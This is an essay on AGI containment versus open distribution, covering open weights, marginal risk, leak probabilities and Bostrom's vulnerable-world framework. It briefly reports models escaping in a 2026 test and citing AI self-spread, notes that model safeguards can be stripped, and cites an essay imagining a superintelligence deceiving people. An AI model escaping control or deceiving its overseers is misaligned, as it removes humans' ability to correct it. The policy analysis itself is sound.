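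In one respect, though, disease is easier to defend against. A single weakness can bring down a network, but a contagious disease dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If a virus would normally pass from each person to three others, blocking just over two thirds of infections would end the outbreak, even with many people unprotected. For example, if cleaner air halved transmission and masks halved it again, each person would infect an average of 0.75 others. If the virus would normally pass from each person to ten others, defenders would have to block more than 90% of infections.

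Defences of this kind work against many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones, so defenders don't have to guess what an attacker will make. Nielsen cites Carl Shulman's half-serious observation that space in a high-security biological laboratory costs only a few times as much as property in San Francisco, which suggests that a rich society could afford much safer buildings. Nielsen also describes a more speculative idea from Hannu Rajaniemi, the chief executive of Red Queen Bio, in which people would wear devices that detect threats in their surroundings and adjust their immune systems in response.

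Nielsen thinks people would have the incentive to protect every building if biological disasters became common or severe enough. Cities adopted fire codes in roughly this way. But cities can learn from a fire that destroys another city, while a pandemic that killed billions would reach all of them before they could make their buildings safer.

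## What is the case for distributing AGI?

Containing AGI has drawbacks and dangers of its own, even though weak defences are a reason to do it. People who favour distribution argue that it would bring more benefits, respect people's freedom, let outsiders check the systems and keep society from depending on a few suppliers. They also argue that restriction would fail. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July that opposes prohibiting open-weight models, makes several of these arguments. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies signed it.

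### The benefits of wide use

Nobody can predict all the useful things people would do with an AGI. A company that kept one to itself would work on problems that its staff knew about and customers would pay to solve, and it might never hear about a farmer's unusual crop disease. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, makes a similar argument in *The Future is for Everyone*. He points out that major inventions have often come from outside established institutions, as when two brothers with a bicycle shop built an aeroplane. He expects invention to be the greatest contribution of superintelligence.

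Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a general-purpose technology does little good until organizations learn to use it. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged their buildings and work around it, which took decades. If every hospital and school has to find out what works for it, thousands of them experimenting at once will probably learn faster than one company could.

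Releasing the weights can also make AI cheaper, because any company with suitable machines can offer the model, and these companies have to compete on price. In the British government's simulated cyberattacks, for example, a long attempt with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost a small fraction of one with Claude Opus. These low prices may not last, however. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another US House committee write in a joint report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, which state support helps them bear.

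The best reply is that people could get most of these benefits by using an AGI without possessing its weights. A hosted service could answer the farmer's question about the crop. Wide access also leaves other obstacles in place. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) observes that AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the benefits that restrictions would prevent, so those benefits are hard to weigh against the risk of a catastrophe.

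### The freedom to build and use technology

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so a government that denied people an AGI to prevent one would be imposing one side's forecast on everyone.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They give three features that make an intervention extraordinary:

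- It is precautionary, meaning that the government acts on harm it expects and not on harm that has occurred. This is harder to justify if a less restrictive measure would also reduce the risk.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product somebody else misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

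An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three features, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be.

Advocates of distributing AGI cite encryption as their main precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages. It also proposed that every system include a way for officials to read private communications, and it opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters printed the code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and policy changes eventually removed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

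The comparison is imperfect because encryption mostly protects the person who uses it, while an AGI without safeguards could help its user attack others. Governments already license explosives before any particular buyer has hurt anyone. The principle about reasonable disagreement can also count against distribution, because someone who fears an engineered pandemic could reasonably object to a release that no later government could undo.

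The argument from freedom is stronger against some restrictions than others. In a statement for Anthropic three days after the open letter, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Passing such a law through a legislature would not bypass normal government, and regulators could base their decisions on test results instead of general fears. The law would still burden companies that had harmed nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention. Their objection is much stronger against a permanent ban on releasing weights.

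### Outside scrutiny

A company that sells an AI model has reasons to overlook the model's faults. The letter's signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, while anyone can examine an open one. With the weights, a researcher can study the activity inside the network, alter it and see how the answers change. Other researchers can repeat the experiment years later on the same model. Users of a hosted service can usually study only its answers, and the company may replace the model at any time.

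Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few companies can build the leading models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs.

Amodei replies that open weights don't necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards. The history of open-source software is a poor guide here because programmers can often point to the faulty lines in a program and suggest a correction. A fault in a neural network may involve millions of weights, so correcting it usually means training the model further.

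Scrutiny also requires far fewer people than a public release would reach. A few hundred independent researchers could examine an AGI's weights on the developer's machines. Their findings would be less convincing if the company chose the researchers or could stop them from publishing, so outsiders would need a right of access that the company couldn't withdraw. Researchers can also study weaker open models, though some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable systems.

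### Independence from a few suppliers

The owner of a hosted service can raise its price, change the model or close a customer's account. A hospital that runs its own copy avoids these risks, and its patients' records never have to leave the building. The signatories of the letter say customers want this kind of control, and also want to keep the skills and knowledge they build up around a model. A larger worry for some people is that whoever controls AGI will have dangerous power over everyone else.

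Relying on a few models is also a security risk. When many products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness can exploit it in all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

But people can become dependent on open models too. The House chairmen compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Some new licences for Chinese models already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

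A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. It depends on the developer only for the next version, so it is much less dependent than a customer of a hosted service. But companies that use the same model share its weaknesses, whether they download it or use a hosted service. More suppliers would reduce that risk, even if they didn't release their weights.

### Would restriction fail anyway?

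Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments can't keep powerful AI from spreading. Many organizations publish their code, data and training methods, and governments can afford even the most expensive training run. Better algorithms and hardware keep making training cheaper, so inspectors would have to watch more and more data centres. Malicious developers could ignore a licensing law.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to respond to each failed measure with a harsher one. A government might begin by restricting open-weight models, then limit hosted access, and eventually control which research people may publish. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

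Restrictions could also lead people to hide their use of a model. The House chairmen note that people can download a model, alter it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. If the government banned the model, a company already using it might not disclose that. The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely on hosted services whose staff watch for them, so restricting those services would mostly take tools away from defenders. Amodei agrees that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

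However, a restriction doesn't have to work perfectly to be worthwhile. In the illustrative calculation in which everyone had an AGI, the chance of at least one successful attack was 55%. If a restriction kept AGI from 99% of would-be attackers, the chance would fall to 0.8%. But the share of attackers it stopped may be much lower than the share of the public, because attackers would try much harder to get around it. If it stopped 99% of the public but only half of the attackers, the chance would be 33%, and most people who could have used an AGI for defence would have lost it.

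The futility argument also depends on some conditions that governments could change. Open models are only months behind partly because companies with a lot of compute choose to publish their weights. Amodei believes China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips. He also thinks Chinese developers stay close through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. If he is right, governments could widen the gap by enforcing limits on chip exports and distillation. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

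This argument is in some tension with the one about independence. If restrictions collapse within months, a few companies can't keep AGI to themselves for long, and if they can, restriction isn't futile. Both arguments can hold if restrictions stop law-abiding people but not criminals. That is plausible for a file that anyone can copy, but less so for an AGI that needs a data centre to run well.

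### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for the spread of powerful AI instead of trying to prevent it. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. They think it could transform society, but over decades, and that people can remain in control of it. They favor resilience, which they define, following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient society would be less likely to suffer harm after a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights, and would suffer less if harm occurred.

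They divide the measures they favour into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Improving the ability to respond, for example by funding research on risks and hiring technical experts into government.
3. Building specific defences, including early warning systems, and encouraging defenders to use AI.
4. Spreading AI and authority over it more widely, through competition, open-weight releases and several regulators instead of one.

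The first three groups of measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that measures in the fourth could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures "cautiously" for now and being ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect, which is a more conditional position than a general defence of open release.

Advocates of distribution mainly object that nonproliferation relies on a single barrier. One theft, or one discovery that makes training much cheaper, could give many people access to a capability nobody had prepared for. The longer a government had relied on the barrier, the worse the result might be.

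They support this with the history of computer security. A fuzzer is a program that feeds unexpected input into other software until something breaks, which reveals flaws faster than any person could. Anyone can download one, yet fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because software makers have better access to their own systems than attackers do. The authors admit that such transitions were painful, and recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

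They also admit that resilience is hard to achieve. It requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals, schools and businesses to improve their defences. The US government has done little of this. Restrictions are tempting because the executive can impose them alone and AI companies bear most of the cost.

In *The missing quadrant*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence and announce a research organization, STABL, to study it. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which would be an early warning that their view of AI is wrong.

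The case for better defences is convincing whether or not AGI becomes public, but it is less clearly a case for releasing an AGI. A developer can publish weights in an afternoon, while a country may need years to strengthen its hospitals and computer networks. If governments are as slow as the authors say, that is a reason to build the defences first. The policy researcher Helen Toner has proposed using the time before a capability spreads to do this.

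Existing defences also face few capable attackers. If an AGI made ten times as many people capable of a biological attack, then to keep the risk the same, the controls on materials and equipment that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would have to cut the share of attackers they let through to a tenth of what it is now.

### Does marginal risk still favour openness?

Supporters of open models often ask critics to show the models' *marginal risk*, which is the risk they add beyond what people could already do with the alternatives. If 1% of would-be attackers could succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 1.1% could with an AI model as well, the model's marginal risk comes from the extra 0.1%. A critic who counted the whole 1.1% would overstate the model's risk by including attackers who could succeed without it.

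*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a method for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. The assessor identifies a threat, considers the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of how much risk open models add, judges how easily society could defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions behind the assessment. The paper found that the research then available was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse.

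The method prevents careless comparisons, but the answer depends heavily on what AI is compared with. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that terrorists' use of AI doesn't make bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk", since information about bioweapons is already online. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is consistent with this view for mid-2025 models. The view is much less plausible for an AGI, which would correct a user's mistakes as well as an expert could.

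| What people already have | Added danger from releasing an AGI's weights |
|---|---|
| Textbooks and the internet | Probably large, since every user gains expert help in every field |
| A hosted AGI with safeguards | The harm that the safeguards, monitoring and account closures would have prevented |
| Another open-weight AGI of equal ability | Close to zero |

The first developer to release an AGI would therefore add much more danger than the second. But developers may approach AGI in small steps. Suppose each of ten successive open models increases the number of people capable of an attack by 30%. Every developer could truthfully report a modest marginal risk, yet after the tenth release, almost 14 times as many people would be capable of an attack as before the first. Regulators can detect this cumulative increase by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools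 available before the first release.

A developer who says that releasing a model adds little danger, because an equally good one is already public, has to accept that the release also adds less benefit. The remaining benefits are mainly more competition and less reliance on one supplier.

Marginal risk is therefore a good argument for releasing models that add little to what people already have, but an argument against releasing the first AGI unless defences have improved enough to offset the new danger. Özcan and colleagues' *Beyond the Binary* proposes a rule for such judgements, under which a developer may release each model only as openly as a rigorous risk assessment justifies. The paper found that developers currently follow very different safety practices and have no common standard for when to release an advanced model openly.

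### What developers have promised and done

OpenAI's founders wrote in December 2015 that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". One of them, Ilya Sutskever, gave this a narrower meaning in a January 2016 email, which OpenAI published in 2024. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

OpenAI later kept the weights of its leading models private for years, then released an open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company saw open source as part of "democratizing access" within a national framework, which it had not described in detail. The next day, Greg Brockman told journalists that OpenAI believed in access and thought having more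 models was good, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later signed the open letter. It supports open models in general, but offers its most capable models as hosted services.

Meta made a more definite promise in early 2024, when Zuckerberg declared that it would build AGI and open-source it, as AI Frontiers recounts. By July 2025 he was writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company released Muse Glimmer, a small open model that can run on a personal computer, but promised developers only a way to access the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company plans to launch more open-weight models soon. Zuckerberg still says that superintelligence should be for everyone,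 but Meta could honour that with a hosted service.

DeepSeek representatives announced in early 2025 that the company intended to build AGI and release it openly. The company has continued to publish model weights, including V4-Pro's. Whether it could publish an AGI may depend on the Chinese government, which has promoted open-source AI as a source of "international influence" but might see an AGI as too valuable to share.

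Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, suspect that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from such rules, but the letter's signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to people who run open models.

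### What governments have done

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for more open-source development to speed up American innovation. It let developers decide whether to release a model. A year later, officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that those models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios pointed out that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models.

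In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The following month, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* described Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight models and proposed a legal safe harbour for open weights.

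The House chairmen published their report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies choose Chinese open models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American systems. Users included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their uses included customer assistance and coding. The chairmen recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

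They also want the United States to build competitive open models of its own. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, describes an investigation into whether American companies have to choose between expensive American systems and cheap Chinese ones. The chairmen concluded that America has no open alternative at the price and performance customers demand.

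This remedy addresses dependence on China but not misuse. The chairmen's most alarming example is an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. In September 2026, an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen write that people can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. An attacker could do the same with an equally capable American model, since, as Amodei observes, the risk of misuse doesn't depend on where a model comes from.

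### How much of this case needs the weights?

Several of the arguments for distribution don't require releasing an AGI's weights. The table compares two more limited alternatives, sharing only an AGI's products and letting everyone use it as a hosted service.

| Argument | Sharing only the products | Hosted access for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of wide use | Partly met, but the owner chooses the problems | Mostly met, though perhaps at a higher price |
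| Freedom | Barely met | Partly met, since people can use the AGI but not alter it freely |
| Outside scrutiny | Not met | Partly met, and mostly met if independent researchers can examine the weights |
| Independence | Not met | Barely met with one supplier, better with several |
| Futility of restriction | Not answered | Partly answered, since fewer people have a reason to seek an uncontrolled copy |

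Of the arguments for distributing AGI, hosted access best satisfies the argument from benefits, which matters to the most people. Few individuals could afford the machines to run an AGI well, so most would use a hosted service even if the weights were public. Saxe similarly wants companies to make advanced cybersecurity abilities widely available in closed models, while monitoring for abuse and responding quickly. But he also wants American developers to release more open weights, because he thinks it would be risky to abandon that market.

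Independence is much harder to provide through company-run services. Competing services would help a customer in a dispute with one company, and the law could limit the reasons for closing an account. Neither would help if a government ordered every company to cut off a person, a political party or a whole country. Anyone with the weights and enough compute, including an attacker, can keep using an AGI after such an order.

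## What would a containment strategy have to guarantee?

Both a hosted service open to everyone and an AGI locked in a government laboratory depend on the owner keeping sole possession of the weights. If a copy gets out, or someone else builds another AGI, the owner's rules apply only to people who still use the owner's system.

No strategy can offer certainty, so a "guarantee" here means a probability of success high enough for the harm at stake. That probability must be much higher for preventing the use of a weapon that could kill billions than for preventing fraud.

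### Bostrom's four routes

Bostrom lists four ways a vulnerable world might avoid devastation: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, greatly improving preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

Stopping all technological development would mean ending invention almost everywhere, and Bostrom would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He thinks narrower limits can make sense, such as discouraging research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. Even if people will eventually invent every dangerous technology, they can try to develop protective technologies first.

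Changing people's motives is unlikely to prevent a disaster that one person could cause, because it would have to work on every would-be attacker. It can help while only a few people are able to cause such a disaster. For instance, if they all work in one kind of laboratory, their employers can screen them.

Preventive policing means catching anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's economic output. Global governance would make states cooperate even when their vital interests conflict. Bostrom thinks policing and governance together could stabilize most vulnerabilities,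 but he leaves open whether they would be worth the risk of oppression.

Containing AGI restricts one technology, but enforcing the restriction takes policing within countries and agreement between them. Containment is attractive because the authorities could watch a few companies and data centres instead of eight billion people. Bostrom similarly suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. This works only while other people lack machines of their own. Likewise, once an AGI's weights are public, a government that wants to prevent misuse has to watch everyone.

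### How containment can fail

If someone commits an atrocity with an AGI's help despite containment, they must have got that help somewhere. They may have had a copy of the contained AGI, used one that somebody built elsewhere, or tricked a service that they were allowed to use. The builder may have lived in a country without any limits. The limits may also have come too late or lapsed too early, or nobody may have noticed the breach in time. Containment therefore has seven requirements:

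1. Nobody steals, leaks or releases the weights.
2. Nobody outside the permitted group builds an equivalent AGI.
3. Permitted users can't obtain dangerous help.
4. The limits cover every state and company able to build an AGI.
5. The limits are in place before the capability exists.
6. The authorities detect breaches in time to act.
7. The limits last until defences are good enough to replace them.

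The AGI must also not spread itself. This concern has been less hypothetical since the July 2026 test escape, which *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) traces to OpenAI's models.

### Keeping the weights in

Theft, a leak by an employee, or an owner's decision to publish can each release an AGI's weights, and nobody can undo the release. The chance of preventing this depends on how many organizations hold an AGI and how careful each one is.

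If each of *n* holders has the same independent chance *p* of leaking the weights each year, the chance of no leak in *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*). The following figures are illustrative because nobody knows the real rate.

| Holders | Yearly chance of a leak from each | Chance of no leak in 10 years | Chance of no leak in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 82% | 55% |
| 5 | 2% | 36% | 5% |
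| 20 | 2% | 2% | Almost none |
| 5 | 0.2% | 90% | 74% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 98% | 94% |

Five holders would have a 90% chance of getting through a decade without a leak if each had a yearly leak rate near 0.2% instead of 2%. The chances would differ if the holders shared weaknesses, such as the same security software, because their leaks would tend to happen together. Thieves might also try harder as the AGI became more valuable.

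A holder's rate depends partly on how many people it lets in. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group guessed the model's location from details of the company's past practices that other hackers had obtained. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but the security executive David Lindner said the breach "was bound to happen" and pointed out that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. The group had access to a hosted model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

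Better security doesn't prevent an owner from deliberately publishing the weights. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which even a very unwise step becomes likely if enough well-meaning people can each take it alone. The outcome then depends on the most optimistic owner. If each of five owners independently had a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication was safe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would publish.

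A record without leaks would be weak evidence that the weights are secure. If five holders went ten years without a leak, we could be 95% confident only that each holder's yearly chance of a leak was below about 6%. Showing that it was below 0.2% would take five holders 300 years without a leak. More useful evidence would come from skilled teams who try to steal the weights and report what they find to someone other than the owner.

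Laboratories that study dangerous viruses have the same difficulty. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) used the same formula to estimate how likely a virus is to escape. American records showed four undetected or unreported infections among laboratory workers in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years have an 18% chance of at least one escape. But the US government's first assessment of a planned laboratory in Kansas implied a rate of 2.4%, which would raise the chance to 91%.

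The government later cut its estimate for the Kansas laboratory from 70% over 50 years to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee objected that the new number relied on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". *Gain-of-Function Research* describes an even wider disagreement. Two researchers estimated that a laboratory of this kind would cause a pandemic once in every 1,000 to 10,000 years of operation. The virologist Ron Fouchier used the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own work, and calculated one pandemic in 33 billion years. Estimates for AGI developers would be even less certain, because they would also depend on what thieves do.

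### Preventing others from building an equivalent

Secrecy doesn't stop others from making the same discovery themselves. Bostrom notes that spies helped the Soviet Union build its atomic bomb, but that the Soviets would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

Distillation lets a rival catch up faster without obtaining a model's weights or making the same discoveries independently. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026) reports that in September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

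This is a particular problem for an AGI that the public can use as a hosted service, because a rival could train its own model on any answer. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies may find it fairly simple to stop direct attempts, but a rival can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. The quality of the copies is less clear. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios says only that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

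The options for dealing with a second AGI depend on when people find it and what its builder does. A government might shut down a forbidden training run before it finishes. If the builder completes the AGI but keeps it private, others can negotiate with the builder as one more holder. If the builder publishes the weights, the result is the same as a leak.

To show that nobody outside has an equivalent system, inspectors would have to account for every data centre able to train one. They would also need to test regularly whether the best outside models remain far behind. No test could show that today, because open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by only months.

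### Covering every state and company

Bostrom considers a biological technology with which one malicious person could kill billions. He argues that it would be unacceptable for any state to lack the necessary controls, even out of respect for privacy or freedom. He compares such a state, however well governed otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

AGI containment can start by covering only the few states and companies with enough compute to build an AGI, although falling costs would increase their number. If the weights leaked, limits on use would have to apply in every country where someone could run them.

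Even the short list includes rivals. Martindale reports that the Chinese government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. A state that stays out can still reverse this failure by joining later, as long as it hasn't released an AGI. But Bostrom points out that negotiations can take decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind.

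Nuclear inspections show how hard it is to prove that nothing has been hidden. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of them. In another 61, which had also agreed to give inspectors additional information and access, it could confirm this only for the material that governments had declared. An AGI agreement would need the stronger kind of conclusion, because knowing that every declared data centre follows the rules is of limited use if a country might have a secret one.

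### Keeping dangerous help from permitted users

A permitted user might get past the safeguards, borrow a colleague's account or split a dangerous project into questions that look harmless. The company can close the account and fix the weakness, but the user keeps whatever they have learned.

Evidence that safeguards work has to come from tests by people who keep trying to get past them. If a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. If the company closes the account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to 5%, but a user who can open another 19 accounts brings it back to 63%. One forbidden answer may not be enough to build a weapon, and a longer project gives the company more chances to notice the attacker. A convincing test would therefore follow determined attackers through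 a whole project and record how much useful help they got before the company stopped them.

### Acting in time

Highly reliable surveillance systems and international agreements take years to develop. Bostrom warns that limits could be needed within hours or days of a danger becoming clear. They could even be needed before it becomes clear, if people can plausibly deny the danger or if officials can't explain it without spreading dangerous information.

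Training an AGI takes longer than a few days, so governments might have more warning than in Bostrom's worst cases. They could waste that time arguing about whether the system is an AGI, as people did after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Limits would be safer if they depended on measured abilities, such as how much a model helps a beginner make a weapon. Limits imposed late can still work if a few owners hold the only copies of the model, but not after a public release. Governments would show they were ready by having laws in force and inspectors who have practised their work before a company begins the training run that might produce an AGI.

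Bostrom suggests that governments could build the means of enforcement in advance and leave them mostly unused. He admits that this would create a system of "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government might switch on for its own purposes.

The authorities also have to notice a breach while they can still act on it. Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* discusses two intervals that the IAEA considers when planning inspections. Detection time is how long inspectors might take to discover that a state has diverted nuclear material, and conversion time is how long the state needs to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb. If inspectors discover the diversion only after the parts are ready, they are too late to prevent the conversion.

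The equivalent of conversion time might be months for a secret training run but only hours for a theft, since a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Monthly inspections might therefore catch an illegal training run but would be too slow to stop a theft. A good test would be to stage a breach without warning the staff and measure how long they take to find and stop it.

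Finding a breach quickly achieves little if the response is slow. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens after a laboratory worker catches a virus like the original strain of Covid-19. Without routine tests, 42% of the simulations led to an outbreak of at least 50 infections. Weekly testing cut this to 20% with a fairly sensitive test and isolation a day later, but only to 30% with a weaker test and a two-day delay. An AGI's owner would have less room for delay, because a copied file, unlike a worker who can recover in isolation, remains a threat wherever it goes.

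How long the limits must last depends on progress in defence. According to Bostrom, a vulnerability closes when people can prevent unacceptable damage at a reasonable cost, or when they can no longer cause it. If no protective technology is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Suleyman says a superintelligence that keeps improving itself would have to be contained "in perpetuity". If leaks occur at any constant rate above zero, the chance of containing it forever is zero.

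Containment is therefore more plausible as a way to gain time than as a permanent arrangement. It fails if the limits lapse, for example because a new government abandons them, while an attack would still succeed. Governments could restore lapsed limits if nobody had released an AGI in the meantime. Before lifting the limits deliberately, officials would need evidence from realistic exercises that hospitals, computer networks and disease control can withstand attackers with an unrestricted AGI.

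### When is partial containment enough?

Partial containment allows some misuse, while strict containment has to prevent practically all of it. The choice depends on how the harm adds up.

If 10,000 people would each use an AGI to steal $100,000, stopping 95% of them would reduce the losses from $1 billion to $50 million. Banks and police could tolerate the remaining thefts and learn from them. But if eight people could each release a disease that kills billions, and the authorities had a 95% chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one succeeded, and nobody would get to learn from the mistake. Bostrom draws the same distinction, using a severe form of global warming as an example where society could tolerate a few polluters, because dangerous emissions take time to accumulate and governments can punish polluters afterwards.

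Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from an easy-to-use weapon by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attacks it would take to devastate civilization. If 1,000 people are willing and able, reducing them to 500 saves civilization only if it would take between 500 and 1,000 attacks to devastate it. If one, ten or 100 attacks would be enough, the reduction makes no difference.

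His reasoning also applies to a restriction that keeps AGI from half of the would-be attackers. A restriction that stopped 999 of the 1,000 would save civilization unless a single attack could destroy it. Halving the number of attackers helps more when few attacks would succeed anyway, but even then it might leave a 33% chance of catastrophe, as in the earlier calculation.

The safeguards on a hosted AGI can treat different kinds of request differently, so its owner could apply partial containment to help with fraud and strict containment to help with biological weapons. But the same weights give the AGI both abilities, so the security protecting the weights has to be good enough for the more dangerous one.

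### Why alignment doesn't meet these requirements

Perfectly aligning one company's AGI would do a great deal to stop permitted users from getting dangerous help. But it would not control other people's systems, which is the central thesis of the case for containment. It therefore meets none of the requirements that concern rivals, other states or thieves. Nielsen adds that people can easily repurpose safety techniques to make a model less safe.

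He allows for one exception, in which a single organization with an aligned superintelligence rises to "totalitarian dominance". Otherwise, he expects other parties to build their own superintelligences, and some of their intentions to conflict. An owner might use an aligned AGI to stop everyone else from having one, but that protection would depend on the owner's decision to enforce containment as well as on alignment.

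Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement*, a reply to Nielsen, asks whom a superintelligence would be aligned with. If it served one faction, it might help that faction commit genocide against another. If it served everyone's welfare, it might hide any discovery that people could use for mass killing, and even deceive them to make them less likely to discover it themselves. The essay compares such a machine to a virtuous state with a monopoly on dangerous capabilities. In that case the machine would do the containing, and people might never find out what it had kept from them.

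### What would distribution have to guarantee?

If anyone may have an AGI's weights, nobody has to keep them secret or stop others from building an equivalent. Safety then depends on defence, and distribution would have to guarantee that:

- Defences stop practically every attempt at a catastrophe, including attempts with an AGI whose safeguards someone has removed.
- They are ready before the release, because nobody can reverse it.
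- They protect small hospitals and poor countries as well as organizations that can afford the most compute.
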